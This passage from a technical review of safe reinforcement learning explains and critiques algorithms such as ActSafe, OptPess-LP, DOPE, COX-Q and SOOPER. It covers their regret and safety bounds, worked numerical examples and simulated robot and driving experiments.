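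The factor $T^6$ comes from how model errors build up over an episode. A wrong prediction at one step can change the cost of all later steps, which contributes one factor of $T$. The proof also bounds how much uncertainty any certified policy can still encounter after $N$ episodes of exploration, and that bound is proportional to $T^2/\sqrt N$. Multiplying the two gives an error in predicted cost proportional to $T^3/\sqrt N$, so $N$ must be proportional to $T^6/\epsilon^2$ to push the error below $\epsilon$. The factor $H+1$ appears because the argument must be repeated for each round of expansion.

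Ignoring the growth of $\gamma_n$ and $\beta_n$, doubling the episode length therefore multiplies the bound by 64, and halving $\epsilon$ multiplies it by 4. For episodes of 100 steps and $\epsilon=0.05$, the factor $T^6/\epsilon^2$ alone is $4\times10^{14}$. The number of rounds can make the bound much larger still, because each step may be very small.

Less noise makes the bound worse. The proof's version of $K$ contains a factor of $1/\sigma^4$ that the theorem statement omits. The proof relies on noise to blur small differences between the predicted and true next states, so when there is little noise, even a small model error has a large effect on the bound. This is a property of the proof technique, and a less noisy environment isn't necessarily harder to learn.

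The bound scales better with accuracy than LB-SGD's $\epsilon^{-6}$, though one counts episodes and the other counts samples. Neither bound is a practical guide to how long to train, and in ActSafe's experiments the user chooses $n^*$ by hand.

### The version that runs on neural networks

Computing the certified set is difficult when states and actions are continuous, so the practical version of ActSafe drops the distance rule and accepts any policy whose cost stays within the budget under every currently plausible model. The robot that studied C's crossing from route D would certify C this way.

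According to As and colleagues, this simpler set lies inside the theoretical one, but their definitions don't imply this. Good data could directly certify a policy that is far from every policy certified so far. Safety doesn't depend on the claim, because the true model is still among the plausible ones. However, the simpler rule can reject a starting policy that outside evidence has shown to be safe, if the model is still too uncertain to confirm it. The optimality theorem covers the theoretical set, so it doesn't automatically apply to the practical version.

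For tasks with camera images, ActSafe learns an ensemble of neural networks, as CERL does, and uses their disagreement as the error bar. The planner replaces the worst-case cost with the predicted cost plus a penalty of $\lambda\|\sigma_n\|$ at every step, and LB-SGD keeps the total within the budget. If $\lambda$ is large enough, this total is an upper limit on the expected cost. The researchers tune $\lambda$ in the experiments, so the safety of these runs is an empirical result.

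### Pendulum and cartpole

The experiments closest to the theory use Gaussian processes on two small simulated systems. In the pendulum task, any angular speed above 6 incurs a cost, and the budget is zero. In the cartpole task, a cart must swing up a pole. Moving more than 0.5 from the centre incurs a cost, and the budget is 0.75. Each learner explored for ten episodes and then used its model to plan a swing-up.

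ActSafe incurred no cost during exploration in either task. A variant that planned with the best-guess model alone, without pessimism, was unsafe in both, as was OPAX, a method that seeks uncertainty without any safety limit. Because the variant otherwise works the same way as ActSafe, this is good evidence that pessimism kept ActSafe safe. These runs used a sampling-based planner with a large penalty for exceeding the budget, which shows that pessimism can keep exploration safe without a log barrier.

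ActSafe's pessimism also lowered its reward below that of the other two learners. Some of that gap may come from excess caution and some from the limit itself, since the other learners gathered data in states that ActSafe had to avoid.

### Safety-Gym from images

The larger experiments use Safety-Gym with camera images and a policy of 750,000 parameters, with the same budget, episode length and run length as CERL's test. A network with random weights can't certify anything useful, so every method first gets 200,000 warm-up steps (4% of the run, or 200 full episodes) that don't have to respect the limit. Claims about safety during learning apply only after this period. A real robot would have to collect the warm-up data under supervision or in a simulator.

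Averaged over ten seeds, ActSafe violated the limit much less than LAMBDA, CPO and another model-based method, BSRP-Lag, in all three tasks. Its return was slightly lower than LAMBDA's. With Doggo, a four-legged robot, ActSafe again stayed safe, and its return was moderately lower than LAMBDA's.

In a separate test of what the log barrier contributes, the researchers replaced ActSafe's log-barrier optimizer, LB-SGD, with the penalty method that LAMBDA uses and gave both versions the same warm-up. Only the LB-SGD version stayed within the limit throughout learning, though its return was slightly lower.

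Another experiment replaced the warm-up with a simulator. The agent practised for 300,000 steps in one version of the goal task and then moved to a version with different motors or floor damping. Without both LB-SGD and pessimism, the transfer was not always safe. Pessimism sometimes reduced the return here too.

### When rewards are sparse

To test exploration, As and colleagues made the three Safety-Gym tasks harder by removing most of the guidance in the reward. In the button task, for example, the robot no longer gets any reward for approaching the button and must come within 0.1 of it instead of 0.3. They compared ActSafe with GREEDY, a baseline that collects data only for the task's reward. ActSafe did substantially better in all three tasks and exceeded the limit only once, in the goal task.

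They also used a sparse version of cartpole, with a budget of 100 over 1,000 steps. The agent receives a reward only when the pole is up and the cart is centred, and it receives a penalty for large actions.

| Learner | How it collects data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | Seeks model uncertainty, then reward | Best policy of the four |
| OPTIMISTIC | Seeks reward plus a bonus for uncertainty | Non-trivial policy, lower return than ActSafe |
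| UNIFORM | Explores with random actions | No useful policy |
| GREEDY | Seeks reward only | No useful policy |

These results support the claim that the objective matters. ActSafe succeeds in the image experiments while planning with LB-SGD, the same optimiser as CERL, so a log barrier doesn't in itself prevent exploration. The risk of premature convergence comes from optimising for reward alone.

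The results are weaker evidence on whether GREEDY fails because better policies lack a certificate. Sparse rewards can make a greedy learner fail even without a safety limit, as in the corridor of doors. Being allowed to take risks also wasn't enough in cartpole, where UNIFORM explored with an unsafe policy at first and still failed to learn a good enough model.

On the same task, 1 million steps of exploration were enough for ActSafe but too few for OPAX, which has no safety limit. OPAX found an optimal policy with 1.25 million steps. According to As and colleagues, ActSafe reaches the rewarding states sooner because it explores a smaller region. The safety limit helped here because it keeps the cart near the centre, where the reward is. If the best policy ran close to the limit, the same restriction could slow the learner down.

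A cleaner test would run a greedy learner and an expanding learner, each with and without the safety limit, on a task with frequent rewards. If missing certificates are the problem, the greedy learner should succeed without the limit and get stuck with it, while the expanding learner should succeed in both cases. None of ActSafe's experiments makes this comparison. CERL's results come closest. CERL, a greedy learner, respected the limit on tasks with frequent rewards, and its final returns were about as high as LAMBDA's. In those tasks, it seems to have certified enough policies from the data it gathered while pursuing reward, without a separate expansion phase.

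## Combining optimism about reward with pessimism about cost

ActSafe ignores reward during its expansion phase. A learner can instead pursue reward and gather evidence about safety in the same episode. When planning, it raises its estimates of both reward and cost, by more where its error bars are wider. The higher reward estimates draw it towards actions it has rarely tried, and the higher cost estimates keep it within the budget. The proofs are simplest when there are few enough states and actions to list, because the learner can then keep a separate estimate for each state-action pair.

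### How OptPess-LP plans an episode

OptPess-LP is the main algorithm in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*. It handles episodes of $T$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ actions, where the reward and cost of each step lie between 0 and 1. It requires a safe policy $\pi_0$ with positive slack $\xi=d-J_c(\pi_0)$, and the basic version also requires the value of $\xi$.

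Before each episode, the algorithm counts how often it has taken action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$. From $n$ such visits it computes the average reward $\hat r$, the average cost $\hat c$ and the share of visits that led to each next state. The error bar is $\beta=\sqrt{Z/n}$, where $Z$ grows only logarithmically with the length of the run. The algorithm then plans with

$$\bar r=\hat r+\alpha_r\,\beta,\qquad \bar c=\hat c+(1+TS)\,\beta .$$

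The 1 in the cost penalty covers the error in the average cost. The $TS$ covers errors in the transition estimates, since a wrong probability for any of the $S$ next states can change the cost of the remaining steps by up to $T$.

The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest raised return among those whose raised cost is at most $d$. This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. Its unknowns are the frequencies $q_t(s,a)$, the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$:

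$$\max_q\sum_{t,s,a}q_t(s,a)\,\bar r_t(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{t,s,a}q_t(s,a)\,\bar c_t(s,a)\le d .$$

Further linear equations make the frequencies agree with the starting state and the estimated transitions. Dividing $q_t(s,a)$ by the total frequency of state $s$ at step $t$ gives the policy.

Early on, the error bars are so wide that there may be no policy whose raised cost is within the limit, not even $\pi_0$. OptPess-LP therefore deploys $\pi_0$, whose safety doesn't depend on the data, until the raised cost of $\pi_0$ falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. From then on, the program is certain to have a solution.

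The solution may be a randomized policy. Once the expected cost of $\pi_0$ is below the limit even under the raised costs, the learner can mix in any other policy with a small probability, so a gap between safe ranges like the one in the hall does not block exploration. OptPess-LP can therefore search for the best safe policy $\pi^*$ rather than the reachable safe optimum.

### Why the reward bonus grows as slack shrinks

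Without a safety limit, a reward bonus only has to cover the error in the estimates. The best policy's estimated value, including the bonus, is then at least its true value, and the policy that the planner chooses has an estimated value at least as high. If the chosen policy turns out to be worse than the best one, its estimate must have been uncertain, and deploying it reduces that uncertainty. Pessimism about cost breaks this argument because the raised cost estimates may rule out the best safe policy, $\pi^*$.

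Suppose the limit on expected cost is 1. The best safe policy, $\pi^*$, returns 1 but has a raised cost of 1.1, so the planner must reject it. The known safe policy, $\pi_0$, returns 0.5 and costs 0.5, and for simplicity its cost has no error bar. A policy that follows $\pi^*$ with probability 5/6 and $\pi_0$ otherwise has a raised cost of exactly 1, but it returns only 0.917. To bring the mixture's estimated return up to 1, the true return of $\pi^*$, the bonus must add 0.1 to the return of $\pi^*$, because the mixture gets five sixths of that bonus, or 0.083.

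If $\pi_0$ costs 0.95 instead, its slack falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The mixture can then include $\pi^*$ with probability only 1/3, and it returns 0.667. The required bonus rises to 1. In general, the extra bonus is

$$\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_0)\big)\times\frac{\text{excess of the raised cost of }\pi^*\text{ over the limit}}{\text{slack of }\pi_0}.$$

OptPess-LP has to allow for the worst case of each quantity. The difference in return is at most $T$. The excess is at most twice the total cost penalty, because the estimates may be too high even before the algorithm raises them. The fallback rule guarantees only half of the slack. Together with the ordinary bonus, these give the paper's factor:

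$$\alpha_r=(1+TS)\Big(1+\frac{4T}{\xi}\Big).$$

The table works this out for five states, two actions and ten steps.

| Slack of the safe policy | Inflation $1+4T/\xi$ | Bonus factor $\alpha_r$ | Episodes on the safe policy before the first plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81 | 4,131 | 136 million |
| 0.05 | 801 | 40,851 | 13.6 billion |

The last column assumes exact estimates, a safe policy that always takes the same path, a planned run of a billion episodes and a 5% chance of failure. With a slack of 0.05, the run would end before the learner had deployed any policy other than $\pi_0$. An engineer could use smaller constants, but the safety proof would no longer apply.

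Much of the inflation comes from episode length. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) analyses a one-step version in which the inflation is $1+2B/\xi$, where $B$ is an upper limit on the mean reward and $\xi$ is the slack. With $B=1$, the inflation is 5 at a slack of 0.5 and 41 at a slack of 0.05.

### What the bounds promise

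With high probability, every policy that OptPess-LP deploys is safe, and its cumulative regret over $N$ episodes is at most of order

$$\frac{T^3}{\xi}\sqrt{S^3AN},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a term for the early episodes on $\pi_0$. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. A learner that stayed a fixed amount below $\pi^*$ forever would have regret proportional to $N$, so the bound rules out permanent premature convergence. It does not rule out a very long wait.

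The same paper offers OptPess-PrimalDual for cases where no safe policy is given, but one with a certain positive slack is known to exist. Like other primal-dual methods, it penalises cost with an adjustable weight, and it plans by ordinary dynamic programming. It estimates costs optimistically but tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt k$ in episode $k$. The early tightening makes the weight grow faster after a violation.

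Its regret has the same leading term, and its violation stays below a constant regardless of the number of episodes. But the paper sums over all episodes before taking the positive part, which allows the error cancellation that Müller and colleagues criticise. The constant is also large. In the example with a slack of 0.5, the proof guarantees that the tightened problem has a solution only after roughly ten million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

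### Optimism about transitions as well

OptPess-LP plans with its estimate of the transitions. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) instead lets the planner choose any transitions consistent with the data. If a rarely tried action might lead somewhere rewarding, the planner can use transitions in which it does. These transitions may make costs look too low, so DOPE adds a cost penalty large enough to cover the difference between the chosen transitions and the true ones. Every deployed policy remains safe with high probability.

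DOPE's regret bound is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt S$. With $S = 25$ states, the bound is one fifth as large, so it reaches the same average shortfall after one twenty-fifth as many episodes.

Bura and colleagues also ran both algorithms 20 times each on small simulated problems. In one, a wireless station had to keep a media player's buffer from running empty, with a limit of five uses of the fast service per ten-step episode. The safe policy used a fifth of that limit. OptPess-LP stayed on the safe policy for a long time, and its regret grew linearly, whereas DOPE left it much earlier. Neither algorithm exceeded the limit. DOPE also uses error bars that narrow when a transition is nearly certain, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from optimism about transitions.

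They also found that DOPE had somewhat lower regret with less cautious safe policies, even though these have less slack, which makes the regret bound worse. Such policies presumably collect more reward during the fallback episodes, which can outweigh the effect of the larger bonus. The safe policy with the most slack is therefore not always the best one to start from.

### Tighter bounds and larger problems

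DOPE sets its penalty as if a transition error at any step could change the cost of the remaining steps by the full $T$. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is too cautious, because the variation in an episode's total cost limits the sum of these effects over all steps. Its algorithm, DOPE+, replaces the $T^3$ in the regret bound with $T^{2.5}$, which makes the bound ten times smaller for 100-step episodes. The paper also shows that DOPE's proof requires a penalty that never rises as data arrive. The original penalty can rise, so the paper provides a replacement.

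No algorithm can have regret below the order of $T^{1.5}\sqrt{SAN}$, even without a safety limit. Yu and colleagues' regret bound has the same dependence on $T$ when the slack is a fixed share of $T$, but it has an extra factor of $\sqrt S$.

All these bounds become useless when there are too many states to count. Kitamura and colleagues instead assume a linear CMDP, in which rewards, costs and transitions are linear functions of $k$ known features of the state and action. Neither the regret bound nor the computing time of their algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, depends on the number of states. The algorithm deploys the safe policy only when its estimate of that policy's cost is too uncertain, and the number of such episodes grows only logarithmically with the length of the run.

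The table compares the bounds on the example with five states, two actions, ten steps and a slack of 0.5. A bound is informative once it falls below $TN$, the largest possible regret. The last column ignores constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Leading term of the regret | Safety during learning | Episodes until the bound is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | $T^3\sqrt{S^3AN}/\xi$ | every policy safe | 10 million |
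| OptPess-PrimalDual | $T^3\sqrt{S^3AN}/\xi$ | bounded violation, with offsetting | 10 million |
| DOPE | $T^3\sqrt{S^2AN}/\xi$ | every policy safe | 2 million |
| DOPE+ | $T^{2.5}\sqrt{S^2AN}/\xi$ | every policy safe | 200,000 |
| OPSE-LCMDP, ten features | $T^4\sqrt{k^5N}/\xi$ | every policy safe | 400 billion |

With a slack of 0.05, every number in the last column is 100 times larger. The last row shows that the linear method has no advantage in a problem this small. It is useful when a few features describe an enormous number of states.

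Some dependence on slack is unavoidable. Kitamura and colleagues cite a lower bound for one-step problems that includes a term of order $1/\xi^2$, which is 4 at a slack of 0.5 and 400 at 0.05. This term doesn't grow with the length of the run. They leave open whether an algorithm could remove the factor $1/\xi$ that multiplies $\sqrt N$ in all the bounds above.

### COX-Q, a version for neural networks

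A robot with a camera has too many states to count and usually no known features that make its dynamics linear. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) keeps optimism under a cost limit but uses neural networks. Its algorithm, COX-Q, learns off-policy, meaning it reuses data from earlier policies. Five networks, called critics, predict the future reward of an action, and five others predict its future cost. COX-Q uses the disagreement within each group of five as the error bar on that group's prediction.

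COX-Q explores by shifting each action away from the one its current policy prefers. Where the predicted cost is within the limit, it shifts in the direction $g_r$ that most increases an optimistic estimate of reward, although the pseudocode also subtracts a cost term here. Where the predicted cost exceeds the limit, it starts with the direction $g_r-\lambda g_c$, where $g_c$ is the direction in which cost rises fastest and $\lambda$ is a penalty weight. If shifting in that direction would lower the predicted reward or raise the predicted cost, COX-Q uses the closest direction that does neither.

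For example, let the two parts of an action be speed and steering to the left, with $g_r=(2,1)$, $g_c=(2,-1)$ and $\lambda=0.5$. The initial direction is $(1,\,1.5)$. It raises reward, but it also raises cost, since $2\times1-1\times1.5=0.5$. The closest direction that leaves cost unchanged is $(0.8,\,1.6)$, so the car speeds up a little less and steers a little more. (The algorithm also weights the directions by how random the policy is in each, which this example leaves out.)

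COX-Q then sets how far the action shifts. For example, if the predicted cost is 8, the limit is 10 and the shift raises cost by 4 per unit, the action can move by at most 0.5. If the predicted cost has already reached the limit and the shift would raise it, the action does not move. Another rule is meant to reduce the maximum shift when recent costs have been high, but the printed formula has the opposite sign.

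These checks are less cautious than those in OptPess-LP. COX-Q chooses the direction using a cost estimate minus its error bar, and the distance using the average estimate. It is pessimistic only when training the policy, which it does by discarding the lowest cost predictions or using an upper estimate.

### How well COX-Q limits cost

Li and colleagues tested COX-Q on simulated robots with a speed limit, on navigation among obstacles and on driving in traffic. The driving test had three scenarios: overtaking, a junction without traffic lights and a T-junction. Each method trained once per scenario for 512,000 steps and then drove 2,000 test episodes. The table shows totals across the three scenarios, with collisions and driving off the road counted as unsafe events.

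| Method | Unsafe events in training | Collisions in 6,000 test drives | Test drives that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 132 | 5 |
| ORAC exploration with similar critics | 10,641 | 143 | 985 |
| CAL | 3,958 | 245 | 19 |
| SACLag | 5,290 | 282 | 2 |
| CPPOPID | 14,179 | 709 | 0 |

ORAC also explores optimistically but does not limit the cost of exploration. In every scenario, COX-Q had at most about half as many unsafe events as ORAC, which supports the claim that its checks reduce this cost. CAL, which uses conservative cost estimates without optimistic exploration, had even fewer unsafe events than COX-Q in training but almost twice as many collisions in the tests. With one training run per scenario, the small difference between 132 and 143 collisions could be due to chance.

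None of these learners was safe while learning. Each collision had a cost of 10 and the cost limit was 0.01, which allowed roughly one collision per thousand drives. COX-Q's final policies had 22 collisions per thousand drives.

On the speed-limit tasks, COX-Q's training cost across ten seeds stayed near or below the limit, especially in the middle and later parts of training. The paper gives that limit as 5 in the main text and 25 in an appendix. In navigation, COX-Q's exploration method made little difference. Reward and cost directions conflicted in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps. The critics also underestimated the rare costs early on, so the robots exceeded the limit in both training and tests.

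No theorem bounds COX-Q's regret or violations. Li and colleagues prove only that their formulas give the right direction and distance if the critics are accurate. They warn that COX-Q does not control costs effectively early in training, when the critics have little data. The critics' estimates may also agree in unfamiliar situations because the critics learn from shared predictions, which would make the error bars too narrow where the learner most needs to explore.

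### Safety filters and safety critics

A safety filter handles safety separately from learning by checking each action the policy proposes and replacing unsafe ones before the agent carries them out. Some filters simulate what would happen next, while others keep the agent inside a set of states from which it can stay safe. A safety critic is a learned estimate of how dangerous an action is, and the agent can use it to reject actions or restrict changes to its policy. Safety critics have achieved strong results, including on real hardware, according to As and colleagues, who also cite a version by Bharadhwaj and others that bounds the probability of an unsafe policy update.

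Filters and critics can work with many standard learning algorithms, but they do not choose which data to collect. As and colleagues object that a filter can therefore cause "arbitrarily bad exploration" and does not guarantee an optimal policy.

Suppose the delivery robot's filter blocks route C for lack of data and sends the robot along route A instead. Each time the policy proposes C, the robot drives on A and earns 0.5, so the learner can't distinguish proposing C from proposing A. It also collects no data on C, so the filter doesn't change. A bonus for uncertainty would not help if the filter kept overriding the choice. The robot would need to take the detour along route D, but the filter doesn't send it there.

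### Can filtered learning still be optimal?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a safety filter need not reduce the final return. The paper requires the agent to avoid failure with probability 1, which is stricter than a limit on expected cost. Its theorem assumes a perfect filter, one that intervenes only if an action could take the agent out of the largest set of states from which it can avoid failure forever.

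A perfect filter never changes the actions of a safe policy, so every safe policy earns the same return with the filter as without it. The filter also makes any policy the learner proposes safe, so no filtered policy can earn more than the best safe policy. The best filtered return therefore equals the best safe return, and an algorithm that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in the filtered environment also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

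This answers the claim that filtering must lower the final return, but only part of the objection about exploration. A perfect filter would let the delivery robot take a route that can never cause a failure, because the filter has the information that the robot lacks, but a filter built from limited data may block that route forever. The theorem also requires an algorithm that converges in the filtered environment, and Oh and colleagues mention sufficient exploration as one of the conditions. They leave the speed of convergence to future work. In the corridor of doors, where every door is safe, a perfect filter never intervenes and the gradient stays almost zero.

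The experiments used a simulated car in two tasks, with five seeds each. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and allowed the action only if the car could reach a safe state. With this filter, the car had no violations during training. A filter based only on a learned safety estimate allowed some violations, though fewer than either unfiltered baseline. Final returns matched or exceeded those of the baselines, and in the task of circling quickly inside a wall, the simulating filter also made learning much faster.

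These results show that blocking dangerous actions can save training time when those actions would only have wasted it. They provide less evidence about hard exploration, since both tasks reward progress at every step and the better filter can simulate the car's future. A learner without such a simulator needs a filter that permits more actions as data arrive, and an incentive to collect those data. To meet both needs, SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, combines a safe fallback policy with optimistic exploration.

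## Exploring while doing the task, with a safe policy to fall back on

SOOPER pursues the task from the first episode, without a separate expansion phase. It adds a bonus for uncertainty and switches to a known safe policy whenever the next action might exceed the cost budget. Wendl and colleagues object that in an expansion phase the agent spends effort learning a policy unrelated to its task, and that nothing limits how badly it performs in the meantime. The delivery robot, for example, gave up 74 in reward on 185 drives along route D before it could use route C.

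### When the fallback takes over

Let $\hat\pi$ be the known safe policy, or fallback, which usually comes from a simulator or from offline data. During an episode, the agent adds up its cost so far, $c_{<t}$. When its current policy $\pi_n$ proposes an action $a_t$, the agent computes

$$\Phi_t=c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q_c^{\hat\pi}(s_t,a_t),$$

where $Q_c^{\hat\pi}$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking $a_t$ and following the fallback from then on. If $\Phi_t<d$, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the fallback takes over and keeps control until the episode ends.

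Suppose the budget is 1 and the cost so far is 0.6, and ignore discounting. The policy proposes an action with a predicted cost of 0.3. The sum is 0.9, so the agent takes the action, which happens to add no cost. The next proposal has a predicted cost of 0.5. The sum is now 1.1, so the agent rejects it and follows the fallback. This should keep the total within the budget, because the earlier prediction of 0.3 already included the expected cost of following the fallback from the state the agent is now in.

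ActSafe has to certify a whole policy before the episode starts, while SOOPER can deploy a policy that would be unsafe on its own, since only the policy and the fallback together have to stay within the budget.

Finding the worst plausible model at every step would take too much computation. SOOPER therefore predicts costs with its best-guess model and adds a penalty of $\lambda\|\sigma_n\|$ per step, as the practical version of ActSafe does. The proof requires

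$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta_N}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar C$ is at least the highest cost of one step, $d_S$ is the number of state variables and $\sigma$ is the noise in the dynamics. With $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, four state variables, $\beta_N=2$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the penalty weight is 5,940. An error bar of 0.0002 at a single step then adds more than 1 to the predicted cost, which is the whole budget in the example. In the experiments, the researchers choose the weight themselves.

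### The safety theorem

Theorem 1 shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode. The proof goes step by step, using the fact that an action passes the test only if the budget covers the cost so far, the cost of the action, and the cost of the fallback from the next state, even under the worst plausible model.

This argument has a gap when the next state is partly random. The proof bounds the cost of a switch to the fallback by an average over all next states, but the agent switches only in the bad ones and continues to incur exploration costs in the good ones. Suppose an action with a predicted cost of 0.3 leads equally often to a state where the fallback costs 0.1 and to one where it costs 0.5. In the worse state, the fallback takes over and the expected total is 1.1. In the better state, the expected total is still below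 the limit of 1, so the agent may accept another action that brings it to 0.99. The average is 1.045, which exceeds the limit.

The excess is at most what random variation can add in the single step before the switch, so it is small if the dynamics are nearly deterministic. An engineer can allow for it by setting the test's budget somewhat below the real one.

### Planning without a constraint

Between episodes, SOOPER trains $\pi_n$ on simulated episodes from its learned model. A simulated episode ends as soon as the policy proposes an action that would trigger the fallback. The policy then receives a final reward equal to the fallback's pessimistic value, which is the return the fallback would earn from there under the least favourable plausible model.

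Suppose a simulated car has earned 3 so far. A shortcut would trigger the fallback, which would earn at least 2 more, so proposing the shortcut scores 5. A permitted route that earns another 5 scores 8, and the planner learns to take it. If the permitted route earned only 1 more, the planner would learn to trigger the fallback instead, which would also be the right choice in reality because the fallback earns at least 2 there.

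This turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one. The switching rule makes any policy safe to run, to the extent that Theorem 1 holds, so the planner doesn't have to rule any policy out. It only has to find the one with the highest score, and most standard reinforcement learning algorithms can do that. It needs no log barrier and no penalty weight that swings up and down. Wendl and colleagues also prove that under the true dynamics, a policy's real return with the fallback is at least its score in the planning problem. (Whether an episode ends depends on the cost so far, so strictly the planner's state has to include that total.)

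SAILR, which Wagener, Boots and Cheng introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), uses the same idea. An intervention rule replaces actions that look too dangerous compared with those of a backup policy, and an ordinary algorithm learns in a modified problem without a constraint. If the rule meets certain conditions and the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy for the modified problem, the final policy has guarantees on return and safety.

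Wendl and colleagues object that SAILR's optimality guarantee depends on interventions becoming rare, and that no stated condition ensures this. SAILR also requires the user to tune the reward for triggering the fallback. In the car example, with a final reward of −10, the planner would learn to avoid the fallback even where it is the best option. SOOPER avoids this by using an estimate of the reward the fallback would actually earn.

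### One bonus for exploration and expansion

The planner maximises the reward described above plus a bonus for uncertainty at each step:

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)+\big(\gamma^t\lambda_{\text{explore}}+\sqrt{\gamma^t}\,\lambda_{\text{expand}}\big)\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\Big].$$

Exploration and expansion can share a bonus because both need better predictions of the dynamics. Better predictions show which permitted behaviour earns more. They also lower the pessimistic cost estimates, so the fallback takes over later or not at all. (The appendix analyses a version with $\gamma^t$ in both places, which gives less weight to uncertainty late in an episode.)

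A learner with a bonus can still converge prematurely if the bonus is too small. In the delivery robot example, route A earns 0.5 and the slow route D earns 0.1, but only D provides data on the better route C, which the safety test still blocks. Suppose the robot knows A perfectly, its error bar on D is $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ drives, and only routes it drives earn a bonus. With a bonus weight of $\lambda$, it prefers D as long as $\lambda/\sqrt n$ exceeds 0.4, the difference in reward between A and D. If $\lambda = 2$, it drives D 25 times and then returns to A for good, long before it has enough data to certify C. If $\lambda = 8$, it drives D for 400 episodes, enough for about a 98% chance of certifying C.

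### The regret theorem

Theorem 2 bounds the cumulative regret over $N$ episodes:

$$R(N)\le O\big(\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\,\sqrt N\big),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the maximum information gain, written $\gamma_n$ in the discussion of ActSafe. The benchmark is the best safe policy $\pi^*$. If $\Gamma$ grows slowly enough, the bound rules out permanent premature convergence, as OptPess-LP's does.

The proof splits each episode's shortfall into two parts. The first is the reward lost when the pessimistic test switches to the fallback unnecessarily, which might happen even if the agent proposed the actions of $\pi^*$. The second is the reward lost because the agent plans with an imperfect model and may propose worse actions. Each loss is at most a constant times the uncertainty along some trajectory, and the proof sets the bonus high enough for the planned score to cover both. An episode with a large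 shortfall must therefore have passed through uncertain states, and its data reduce that uncertainty. The total uncertainty that $N$ episodes can encounter grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{N\,\Gamma}$.

### What the fallback has to do

The fallback policy must be safe under every model that is plausible before learning starts. For the regret theorem, its expected cost from every state must also be no higher than that of $\pi^*$, including from states the fallback would never enter.

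In the hall with the pillar, suppose the fallback always returns to the left-hand route. This fallback is safe from the start, but a robot already on the right would have to cross in front of the pillar, which may cause more collisions than driving on. The test then blocks the right-hand route, however much data the robot collects. Wendl and colleagues acknowledge this case and say that SOOPER then converges to the best policy it can safely reach with the given fallback. A fallback that stops the robot could let it explore both sides if stopping is harmless, though this fallback would earn little reward.

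The proof also requires a positive margin $\delta_c$ between the budget and the expected total cost if the agent follows $\pi^*$ up to some point and then switches to the fallback. The paper defines this margin as the minimum over all possible histories, so it is not enough for $\pi^*$ to stay below the budget on average. For example, suppose $\pi^*$ causes 0.15 collisions per episode against a budget of 0.2. After one collision the cost so far is 1, which exceeds the budget, so the fallback controls the rest of the episode. If each switch lowers the reward by 4, $\pi^*$ loses about 0.6 per episode under the switching rule, and more data cannot reduce that loss. The theorem therefore fits problems where costs build up gradually and the best policy nearly always stays within the budget.

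A further condition appears only in the proof. Whether the test accepts an action of $\pi^*$ depends on how uncertain the agent is about that action, and the proof needs data on it. It gets them from the fallback's own randomness by assuming that the fallback adds Gaussian noise to its actions and so occasionally tries anything. This introduces the constant

$$C=p_{\max}\,(2\pi\sigma_a^2)^{d_A/2}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{D_A^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\Big),$$

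where $\sigma_a$ is the size of the noise, $d_A$ is the number of action variables, $D_A$ is the largest distance between two actions, and $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability density that $\pi^*$ gives to any action.

For a car with steering and throttle each between −1 and 1, $D_A^2=8$. If $\pi^*$ is about as random as the fallback, $C$ is roughly 9 million at $\sigma_a=0.5$ and more than $10^{173}$ at $\sigma_a=0.1$. The regret bound contains the square of $C$. For a deterministic fallback, $C$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. A noisier fallback would improve the bound, but it has to be safe despite the noise.

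### Smoothness constants and calibrated uncertainty

Wendl and colleagues assume known limits on how fast the dynamics, rewards, costs and error bars change. The theoretical bonus depends on the limits for the dynamics and the reward. It also contains $C/\delta_c$, so it grows as the margin shrinks, as in finite problems. The margin depends on $\pi^*$, which the learner is trying to find, so nobody could compute the exact bonus in advance.

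Several of the experiments use costs that count collisions, which also break the assumption because they jump from 0 to 1 on contact.

The uncertainty estimates must also be calibrated, meaning that the error bars contain the true dynamics, as in ActSafe's theory. Wendl and colleagues rely on practical evidence that this holds for the neural networks in the experiments. If the networks agree on a wrong prediction, the pessimistic cost may be too low and the fallback may take over too late.

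### Reading the regret bound

The power 7/2 comes from the number of times that pessimism enters the proof. The width of the error bars, $\beta_N$, grows about as fast as $\sqrt\Gamma$. The constant that bounds the loss from unnecessary switches is proportional to $\beta_N^3$, and the regret bound contains its square, which gives $\Gamma^3$. The total uncertainty along the way contributes another $\sqrt\Gamma$. (The main proof prints this constant as proportional to $\beta_N$, which would give only $\Gamma^{3/2}$. The appendix on unknown rewards has the cube.)

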